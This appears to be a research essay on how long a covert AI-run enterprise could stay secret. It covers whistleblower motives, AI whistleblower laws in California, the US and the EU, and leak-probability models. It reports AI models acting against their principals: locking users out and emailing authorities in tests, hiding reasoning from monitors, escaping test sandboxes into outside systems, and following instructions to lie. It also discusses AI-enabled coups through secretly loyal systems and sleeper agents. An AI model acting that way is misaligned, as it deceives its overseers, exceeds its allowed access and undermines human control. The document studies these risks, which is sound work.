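For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers and used interviews and press coverage to work out why each one acted. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. In the table, the lower figure counts only clear cases, and the upper figure also includes cases where the evidence was unclear.

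| Influence | Effect | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Conscience | Towards speaking | 87–100% |
| A grudge | Towards speaking | 33–63% |
| Money | Towards speaking | 27% |
| Social standing | Towards speaking | 3–37% |
| Social pressure | Towards silence | 47–77% |
| Fear of retaliation | Towards silence | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | Towards silence | 40–83% |
| Fear of legal consequences | Towards silence | 17–60% |

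All 30 people spoke out, and most became famous for it, so the sample is weak evidence about those who stayed silent. Whistleblowers also have an interest in claiming noble motives. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by comparing several accounts of each case and looking at colleagues who had kept quiet. They also cite a study in which pharmaceutical whistleblowers ranked integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons, even though they stood to receive a share of the money recovered.

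Insiders who speak out of conscience must first believe that the enterprise is doing something wrong. A screenwriter who learns that a machine devises the plots may feel cheated, but a member of the Omega Team who sees the plan move from making cartoons to displacing governments has a much stronger reason to go to the authorities. The Omegas' idealism probably keeps them loyal while they believe in the plan, but makes them more likely to expose it if they stop believing.

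At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first raised the matter within a year of discovering it. Half of them went to someone inside the organisation first, but at least 83% eventually told an outsider. A controller would therefore often get a warning, and how the controller responds to the first complaint may matter more than anything in the employment contract. At least 77% of the sample spoke while they still had the job, so dismissal triggers disclosure less often than the Bühler case at Crypto AG might suggest, though it can still turn an internal complaint into an external one.

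Some leaks have no motive. Beri and Baker quote the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on San Francisco's "rumour mill", in which the same small circle works on AI all day and socialises together at the weekend. Members of a secret group recruited from that circle would keep running into friends who are unusually good at working out what a slip means.

### What keeps people quiet

There is some evidence that companies use money to buy employees' silence. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that American companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their accounts. Those that granted more options were also more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations. Options lose value when the share price falls, so employees who hold them lose money when the fraud comes out.

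A covert enterprise could not copy this exactly. A share in a company with a hidden owner is hard to sell, and an employee cheated out of it cannot sue without exposing the arrangement. High cash pay would work better, as it did for Madoff's programmers, but an employee who already has the money has less to lose by talking.

Loyalty matters too, but it can shift surprisingly easily. In experiments by the psychologists Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), people who had just written about the importance of fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than people who had written about loyalty. The core group would be small and close, which favours loyalty, but a member who comes to see the project as unfair to everyone outside it may give those friendships less weight.

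Insiders have good reason to fear retaliation. Organisations retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, and roughly half suffered in their careers. Four people received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. Fear deters someone less if they can leave easily, as an engineer with offers from several AI companies can.

Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing, even though this gave them something to hide. Without a leniency programme like the one for cartels, a guilty director or lawyer would have to negotiate individually with a prosecutor, and would probably do so only when an investigation was already close.

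A secrecy agreement is weaker than it looks, because to enforce it the enterprise would have to go to court and disclose who was suing and what the secret was. It works mainly by frightening people who have not realized this.

### The exit agreements at OpenAI

The best-documented attempt to keep AI staff quiet by contract ended in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. According to the news site Vox, the agreement also forbade anyone who signed it from acknowledging that it existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little help.

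Kokotajlo's refusal shows that people respond differently to the same incentive. If one person in fifty would refuse $2 million for silence, an organisation that makes the offer to fifty people should expect about one refusal. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

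### The disclosures of 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger was still an employee and used his own name. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

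Other employees spoke through reporters. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The disclosure closest to the Omegas' secret came in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models were hard to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models.

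The Omegas have to conceal a lead in AI, and here many people described such a lead to a single reporter. If 5,000 people at the two companies knew about these models and 25 of them spoke, the rate would be 0.5%, within the range of 0.1% to 1% a year suggested by frauds and cartels. But the 5,000 is a guess, some of the sources may have worked elsewhere, and other employees may have talked to other reporters. The companies had also revealed part of the secret themselves, when an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that relied on an unreleased model.

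These people all worked for famous companies and could criticise them lawfully. They didn't have to prove that their employer existed or reveal who owned it, and reporters already wanted to hear from them. Some of the anonymous sources may have broken a confidentiality agreement, but none had to confess to a crime, as a guilty nominee director would, and then persuade a stranger that the story was true. For these reasons, the rate at which AI company staff speak out is probably too high for a covert enterprise's directors and lawyers. It may be about right for the researchers in its core group, who come from the same profession and might have the same fears.

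Speaking out also had visible results in 2026. This could encourage others, since doubt that anyone would act is one of the main deterrents. Within three weeks of Coxon's resignation, the heads of both companies had called for slower development and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. The resignation was only one cause, because the companies had also disclosed several security incidents in those weeks. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" among the reasons for binding safety standards.

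### California's law

California has a whistleblower law written for AI staff, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer" that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that it protects two overlapping groups:

- Any employee may report a breach of the law, including SB 53 itself.
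- Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

A catastrophic danger is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. It must also have one of certain causes, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The employee may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the list does not include reporters. National Law Review says that an employer may not enforce a contract that prevents these disclosures.

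The law covers developers whether or not they are publicly known. A frontier developer that earns more than $500 million a year, counting its affiliates, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A group like the Omegas could not publish one without revealing itself, so it would break the law by staying secret. Any employee with a Californian contract could report this, but only if they knew what the group had built.

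The protection has gaps. Amendments to the bill removed contractors, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late changes that narrowed eligibility. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which LawAI thinks will not deter a company of that size. But employees may also sue for damages, and the California Legislature provided for the company to pay their legal fees if they win.

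### The federal bill

No federal whistleblower law is written for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. He blamed restrictive severance and secrecy agreements for discouraging disclosures in his office's statement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

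The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. That is a much lower bar than California's threshold of 50 casualties. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, and workers could not sign these rights away. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but object to wording that protects a warning about danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond". They fear that an employer could use any cosmetic response as a defence. They also note that the bill does not stop an employer from retaliating through a worker's visa and leaves out researchers at independent testing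 organisations.

In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The watchdog group POGO reported on 18 September that the Senate had failed, by 50 votes to 46, to take up its version of that bill, and might negotiate with the House without a floor debate. That would make the amendment harder to add. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that wider talks on AI safety had also stalled by the end of September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft from those talks would override state AI laws. A federal law could therefore weaken California's protections as well as add to them.

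### European channels

European protection is broader. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI send documents anonymously, in any EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The authority normally has three months to tell them what it has done about the report.

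The directive covers contractors, suppliers' staff and board members as well as employees. It also covers some reports to the press, mainly when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

New EU transparency rules could make ordinary staff useful witnesses. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that interactive AI systems must now tell users they are dealing with AI, and that deepfakes must be labelled. A European clerk who discovers that the regional manager on a video call is a simulation may therefore have found a breach of the law, even if the clerk knows nothing about the hidden owner.

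### Rewards, and who qualifies

American agencies also pay for information. The SEC gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. The Internal Revenue Service pays 15 to 30% when more than $2 million is at stake, and the Treasury has a similar programme for money laundering and sanctions offences. But few informants receive awards. Beri and Baker report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people, or one for roughly every 530 tips.

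A gatekeeper who took part in a crime can still be rewarded for reporting it. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS in Switzerland, helped American clients hide money from the tax office, then told the US authorities how the bank did it. He went to prison for his own part, and in 2012 the Internal Revenue Service paid him $104 million. The risk of prison and the prospect of a reward might both persuade a lawyer who had hidden an AI enterprise's profits to speak.

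The size of the reward depends on the offence. If the enterprise had evaded $1 billion in tax and the government recovered it all, an informant could expect at least $150 million. If it had paid its taxes and broken no other law, an informant would receive nothing under these programmes, and the federal AI bill would not add a reward. Beri and Baker recommend a reward for AI whistleblowers, perhaps above 30%, because AI staff who speak out give up such lucrative careers.

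| Law or programme | Nominee director | Contractor | Foreign employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if also an employee | No, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | Only if Californian law governs the contract |
| Federal AI bill, not yet law | Perhaps, as an independent contractor | Yes | In the US, yes, but with no protection for a visa |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | Yes | Yes, whatever their nationality, if EU law applies to the work |
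| US reward programmes | Can receive money, but less or none for planning the offence | Can receive money | Can receive money |

The last row concerns payment, not protection from retaliation. The people with the best evidence about a covert enterprise would often have the least legal protection. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes that American regulators accept tips from abroad but have limited power to shield the people who send them. None of these laws automatically excuses a nominee for signing false papers.

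### Dividing the secret into compartments

An organisation can also reduce leaks by dividing its work into compartments, so that each person learns only what their job requires. At least 90% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers knew the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing, which suggests that people who know only a fragment seldom manage to expose much. Some of them may have tried and failed, in which case they would be missing from lists of notable whistleblowers.

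Suppose 100 people know the whole secret and each has a 0.5% chance per year of exposing it. The risk of exposure over five years is then 92%. If the enterprise reorganises so that only ten know, the risk from those ten is 22%. The other 90 still see odd things. If each has a 0.5% chance per year of reporting one, and one report in twenty leads to exposure, the total risk is about 30%, still far below 92%. But with 4,500 such people instead of 90, exposure would be almost certain, so compartmentalising the secret protects a large enterprise only if reports from its staff almost never lead to exposure.

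The best-known example of dividing a secret into compartments is the American project to build the atomic bomb, which employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. But staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because nobody had told them how the material behaved. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the army had to tell the plant's engineers part of the secret before they could make the plant safe. Compartments also did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the centre of the project, from passing what he knew to the Soviet Union.

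A business can face the Oak Ridge problem too. A battery engineer who doesn't know where a design came from, for example, cannot ask its author why the prototype catches fire. In a covert enterprise, AI could take over much of the coordination between sites, since it would have information about every site's work and could answer the engineer directly. That would reduce the need for human managers who know about the whole operation, but it would also put the whole secret in one system.

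People in compartments are also free to talk about anything nobody has told them to hide. An engineer who believes the other site is staffed by brilliant colleagues has no reason to keep quiet about them when a former classmate is looking for a job. If the company forbids such conversations, the engineer learns that it has something to hide.

### Whether AI workers keep secrets better

An AI worker has no spouse to confide in, no career to protect and no use for a reward. Its owners can also lawfully delete it if they fear it will talk. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that present machines are not aware that their work might be illegal, so none could blow the whistle until engineers built agents that understand norms.

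An AI model has done something close to whistleblowing in a test. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and instructions to take initiative. The model frequently took drastic steps, including locking users out of their systems and emailing the press and law enforcement.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) staged a wider range of misconduct and found that the rate of reporting to outsiders varied greatly between model families. Agents reported more often when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. Most real office work is complex and involves many tools and detailed procedures, so an AI processing invoices would probably report less often than one in a short, dramatic test.

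Models can also misjudge what deserves a report. In another set of tests that Anthropic published in October 2025, some models tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy.

All these models are now old, and the rate changes so much with the instructions that we can't assume it holds for new ones. A covert enterprise would constantly need its AI to lie, and more recent evidence points towards obedience in at least this respect. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to state things it knows to be false.

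Even a tiny rate of reporting could matter, because an AI does so much work. If the enterprise's AI handled 10,000 tasks a day and one in a million led it to write to a regulator, it would send a message about every 100 days. The copies also share the same dispositions, so a situation that prompts one to report its owners could prompt thousands to do the same, whereas human employees differ and a bad quarter may drive only one of them to talk.

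The core group could train its AI not to report anything and block messages to the authorities, but neither measure is reliable. A business has to send email to strangers, and an AI that is very good at deceiving outsiders may also deceive its owners. One researcher warned Mills that models smarter than people will be able to trick them. Tegmark's Prometheus tricks the Omegas.

An AI may also expose its owners without intending to report them. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic disclosed its fourth case of a Claude model reaching outside systems during such tests, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed American and Australian government websites. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare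 breach* (2026) reports that one OpenAI agent breached an Australian health-insurance portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September.

That delay suggests that an intrusion can go unnoticed for months, at least when the victim is not looking for one. But the owner of a system usually keeps its own access logs, which the intruder's employer cannot delete. OpenAI and Anthropic could apologise and publish an account of what happened, but a covert enterprise would have to hope that investigators did not trace the intrusion to its rented computers and then to the company that paid for them.

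## Leak risk for a small, a medium and a large enterprise

How long a covert AI enterprise stays secret depends on how many people know about it, how often they talk and how often outsiders find out on their own. The estimated number of people who know ranges widely, from 3 to 13 in the small enterprise, 5 to 84 in the medium one and 10 to 785 in the large one. The estimates below use 6, 20 and 90 people, roughly the geometric means of those ranges. The leak rates are 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% per person per year, in line with the evidence from frauds and cartels.

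The estimates need a separate rate for exposure by outsiders, which no study measures directly. Large-company frauds have about a 17% chance of exposure each year, and outsiders probably account for a third to a half of that, or about 6–9% a year. The medium enterprise, with $1 billion in revenue, is closest in size to those companies, so 6% is a reasonable figure for it. Larger enterprises attract more attention, so the estimates use guesses of 3% for the small enterprise and 12% for the large one. All three rates may be too high for a business that cheats nobody, or too low for one whose products make competitors suspicious.

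### One calculation in full

Take the medium enterprise over three years, at the middle leak rate:

1. Twenty people for three years make 60 person-years. The chance that none of them exposes the secret is 0.997^60, or 0.835.
2. The chance that outsiders fail to discover it in any of the three years is 0.94^3, or 0.831.
3. The secret survives only if both hold: 0.835 × 0.831 = 0.694.
4. The chance of exposure is therefore 1 − 0.694, or about 31%.

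With *N* people who know, a leak rate of *p*, an outside discovery rate of *q* and *t* years, the general form is:

*chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt) × (1 − q)^t*

| Enterprise | Years | Outsiders alone | With insiders, low leak rate (0.1%) | Middle (0.3%) | High (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (6 know) | 1 | 3% | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| | 3 | 9% | 10% | 14% | 24% |
| | 10 | 26% | 31% | 38% | 60% |
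| Medium (20 know) | 1 | 6% | 8% | 11% | 23% |
| | 3 | 17% | 22% | 31% | 55% |
| | 10 | 46% | 56% | 70% | 93% |
| Large (90 know) | 1 | 12% | 20% | 33% | 64% |
| | 3 | 32% | 48% | 70% | 95% |
| | 10 | 72% | 89% | 98% | Over 99% |

Outsiders are a larger danger than insiders at the low leak rate, whatever the enterprise's size, so hiring more discreet people would achieve little. At the high rate, insiders are the larger danger in all three enterprises, by a wide margin in the large one.

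The number of people who know matters most in the large enterprise. At the middle leak rate, its three-year leak risk is 38% if only ten people know and over 99% if 785 do. For the small enterprise, the corresponding risks are 11% and 19%.

The table leaves out unwitting staff, which makes the large enterprise look safer than it is. If each of 10,000 such people had a one-in-100,000 chance per year of starting an inquiry that exposed the enterprise, together they would have about a 10% chance per year of exposing it, nearly as high as the outsiders' chance.

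### When several people turn at once

The formula assumes that insiders decide independently whether to talk. Suppose instead that the 20 insiders of the medium enterprise talk only after a shock, such as an arrest, which happens in one year out of 20, and that each then has a 6% chance of talking. Each insider's average leak rate is still 0.3% a year, but the yearly chance that somebody talks falls from 5.8% to about 3.5%. For the 90 insiders of the large enterprise, it falls from 24% to 5%, because somebody almost certainly talks after a shock but nobody talks in the other 19 years out of 20.

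That comparison understates the large enterprise's risk, because 90 people have more dismissals, divorces and tax disputes than 20. If every group of 20 had its own shocks, the yearly chance of a leak among 90 people would be about 15%. Sharing directors and lawyers across companies would lower it towards 5%, but each shock could then expose more companies.

Clustering also affects whether anyone believes the leak. Suppose outsiders act on one in 20 disclosures made by a person alone, but on half of those made by three people together. Three separate disclosures would then expose the secret about 14% of the time, while a quarrel that led the same three people to come forward together would expose it 50% of the time. A fired insider would therefore have reason to look for others, as Hans Bühler did after Crypto AG fired him.

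Dismissing people who seem unreliable may not reduce the risk of a leak. When Grimes let the leak rate rise as conspirators disappeared, each remaining person was twice as likely to talk once their number had halved, so the overall risk stayed about the same. He assumed that those who disappeared could no longer talk, but a dismissed accountant could still do so.

A close-knit group may nevertheless keep its secret for longer than the formula predicts, because its members tend to be loyal or disloyal together. If half of all groups of 20 had a leak rate of 0.1% and the other half had a rate of 1%, insiders would expose 18% of the loyal groups and 87% of the others over ten years, or 52% overall. The formula gives 67% for the average rate of 0.55%. The core group cannot be sure which kind it is before a crisis tests its members' loyalty.

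### How long the secret has to last

The ten-year rows matter only if the enterprise needs ten years. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a scenario in which AIs that automate AI research produce extremely powerful systems after a few months, and finds it at least plausible that AI companies would want to do this in secret. One objection it lists is that the risk of a leak grows with both the magnitude of the development and the number of people who know. If so, the leak rates from ordinary business frauds may understate the risk for the core group.

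Some ways of making money also need very little time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that having sole access to an idea, even briefly, can be profitable, because the owner can trade on the knowledge that a market-moving technology has become feasible. A group that traded this way would need brokers and a bank, but no factories.

Physical business is much slower. The Omegas' hardware programme takes about two years in Tegmark's story, and real projects often take longer. TSMC announced its first advanced chip factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A new drug usually spends several years in clinical trials, and a better AI cannot make patients' bodies respond faster. Permits and grid connections also depend on officials and utilities that the enterprise does not control.

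The next table gives the largest number of people who could know if the enterprise wanted to keep the risk from insiders below 20%.

| Time needed in secret | Low leak rate (0.1%) | Middle (0.3%) | High (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 446 | 148 | 44 |
| 1 year | 223 | 74 | 22 |
| 3 years | 74 | 24 | 7 |
| 10 years | 22 | 7 | 2 |

At the middle rate, 148 people could keep the secret for six months at the same risk as seven people for ten years. An enterprise that needed secrecy for only a few months could therefore have a lawyer in every country who knew the secret.

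These limits ignore the risk from outsiders. At the assumed rates, outsiders alone bring the risk to 20% after about seven years for the small enterprise, three and a half years for the medium one and 21 months for the large one. After that, even the smallest headcount would not keep the total risk within 20%.

A real enterprise would also grow. If it spent one year at the small size and two at the medium size, its chance of exposure at the middle leak rate would be about 25% by the end of the third year. Each year it then spent at the large size would carry a 33% chance of exposure. Staying small until exposure no longer mattered would therefore be safest, but the enterprise might have to expand to get the money and computing power it needed to reach that point.

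### The case that a small group could do it

Bostrom's argument about secret projects concerns building a powerful AI, but it also applies to a group that then goes into business. KatjaGrace (2014) explains it in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group. If researchers elsewhere have already published most of the necessary insights, a small team might only have to put them together. Authorities could easily monitor a very large project but would have trouble tracing a small one that was secret from the outset. They might also fail to notice what was happening, for example if companies and academics fought the idea that their research was dangerous.

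*Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes Bostrom as writing that AI research "requires only a personal computer". That premise is out of date, because the leading developers now train their models on enormous numbers of specialised chips. The Omegas work inside an AI company that already has the chips, and a modern version of Bostrom's argument probably needs the same starting point. Carrigan also objects that Bostrom wrongly assumes technology firms are not already bound up with the national security apparatus. If they are, a secret team inside a large AI company would begin in one of the places a government is most likely to be watching.

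Bostrom also saw a weakness in human conspiracies that a unified AI would not have. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the rest, then 35 of those 60 might do the same to the other 25. Every member therefore has reason to fear the others as the group gets closer to power. In a covert enterprise, a member who expected to be pushed out might go to the authorities first.

Removing people would solve both that problem and the leak problem. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson and co-authors, explains how AI could do it. Even dictators today depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse or talk. AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking could replace them. A chief executive could direct an AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, and those systems could pass the loyalty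 on to their successors, without anyone else knowing. Researchers have already demonstrated AI "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them.

This case is stronger than Tegmark's because far less has to stay hidden. According to *AI-enabled coups*, the people most likely to attempt such a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. The leader of a frontier AI project already has a famous company, a bank that knows who owns it and a lawful reason to buy chips. The only secret is whom the AI obeys, and one person could keep it. At the middle leak rate, one person has about a 1% chance of exposing a secret within three years.

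Reducing the number of people who know helps a covert business empire less. If the large enterprise cut that number from 90 to one, its three-year risk would fall from 70% to about 32%. Nearly all the remaining risk would come from outsiders.

### The case that it would not stay small or hidden

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could get so far ahead. The Omegas need three things at once: very sudden advances, technologies that improve a broad range of abilities, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project for long. *What are reasonable AI fears* quotes Hanson as saying that these are "each quite rare".

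Hanson's reason is that intelligence consists of being good at many separate tasks, and that progress comes from thousands of small improvements. The rest of the world is also working on those improvements and sells many of them, so a small project would have to innovate faster than everybody else combined. Hanson compares this to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who single-handedly forges an "industry" and carries it into the town square to demand obedience. Secrecy stops others from copying the project's gains, but it makes the task harder by cutting off the income from selling them.

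In 2014, Hanson expected software to rival human abilities perhaps in centuries, but general-purpose models have since improved at many different tasks at once. His point about rivals has held up better. In November 2026, insiders said that two companies had models far ahead of the public ones.

Hanson thinks rapid growth is possible. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) cites his estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. In such an economy, a company that doubled its revenue every month would not look suspicious. But its competitors would have similar AI, so it would have no secret lead to protect.

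In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Small groups usually sell or lease a new technology to the rest of society, because its usefulness depends on the scale of its use. Christiano also thinks that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's.

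These objections apply more strongly to the Omegas' takeover than to the three enterprises in the table. The large enterprise earns $20 billion a year, about 0.02% of the world economy, and could do so with a modest advantage in a few industries, without having to out-innovate everyone. It would still have to explain its profits, purchases and computing.

Computing is the easiest of these to study, because researchers have worked out how governments might find data centres that break a future AI treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. It also estimates that chips do about 1.6 times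 as much work per watt each year, so a site just small enough to escape notice could do about four times as much work on the same power after three years.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the United States and China, in a determined joint effort, could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Even so, *Additional research for Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects. A comment in it quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

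A covert enterprise would not have to hide its data centres as a treaty-breaker would. The Omegas' building looks like an ordinary cloud business, and a satellite image cannot show who gives the orders inside. Investigators would need financial records and human sources. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using financial intelligence to spot chip rentals and hiring, interviewing researchers and those close to them, and running sting operations in which a fake secret project tries to recruit staff. Such stings would make recruitment dangerous for a real secret project, because any candidate might be an informer. Even a candidate who was not an informer, but who declined after hearing the plan, would know the secret and have no stake in it.

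Existing AI projects have many potential witnesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts hundreds of employees in a typical large project, plus workers at suppliers who could report an undeclared data centre. AI may make such witnesses more valuable to investigators. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that cheap technical surveillance and widespread disinformation will make human sources more important.

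### Where the two sides part

Both sides could accept the formula and still reach opposite answers. With the middle leak rate and the small enterprise's exposure to outsiders, three people who need secrecy for six months face a leak risk of about 2%. Ninety people who run the large enterprise for ten years face a risk of 98%.

The biggest disagreement is about how suddenly one group would pull ahead. If its AI improves enormously within months and no one else's does, the group needs little time and can tolerate many insiders. Hanson and Christiano expect rivals to keep up more closely. The group would then have to trade for years to gain anything decisive, and rivals might catch up before the secret gets out.

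They also differ on whether power can come from the AI alone. Davidson and co-authors describe people who already control an AI company, a government or an army, so replacing human subordinates with loyal machines removes most of their obstacles. A hidden group starts without those positions. It has to buy land, persuade customers and satisfy banks, and even if it employs nobody, it doesn't control the people it deals with.

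The remaining assumption is how hard anyone looks. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that intelligence agencies did not seem to be searching for promising AI projects, and he expected them to start once respected scientists believed that superintelligence was close. Most of the detection methods above assume a treaty that does not exist. If governments adopted them to enforce one, the outside discovery rate could rise well above the 3–12% assumed here, even for enterprises unrelated to the treaty. At 30% a year, outsiders alone would expose about two-thirds of such enterprises within three years, no matter how few people knew about them.
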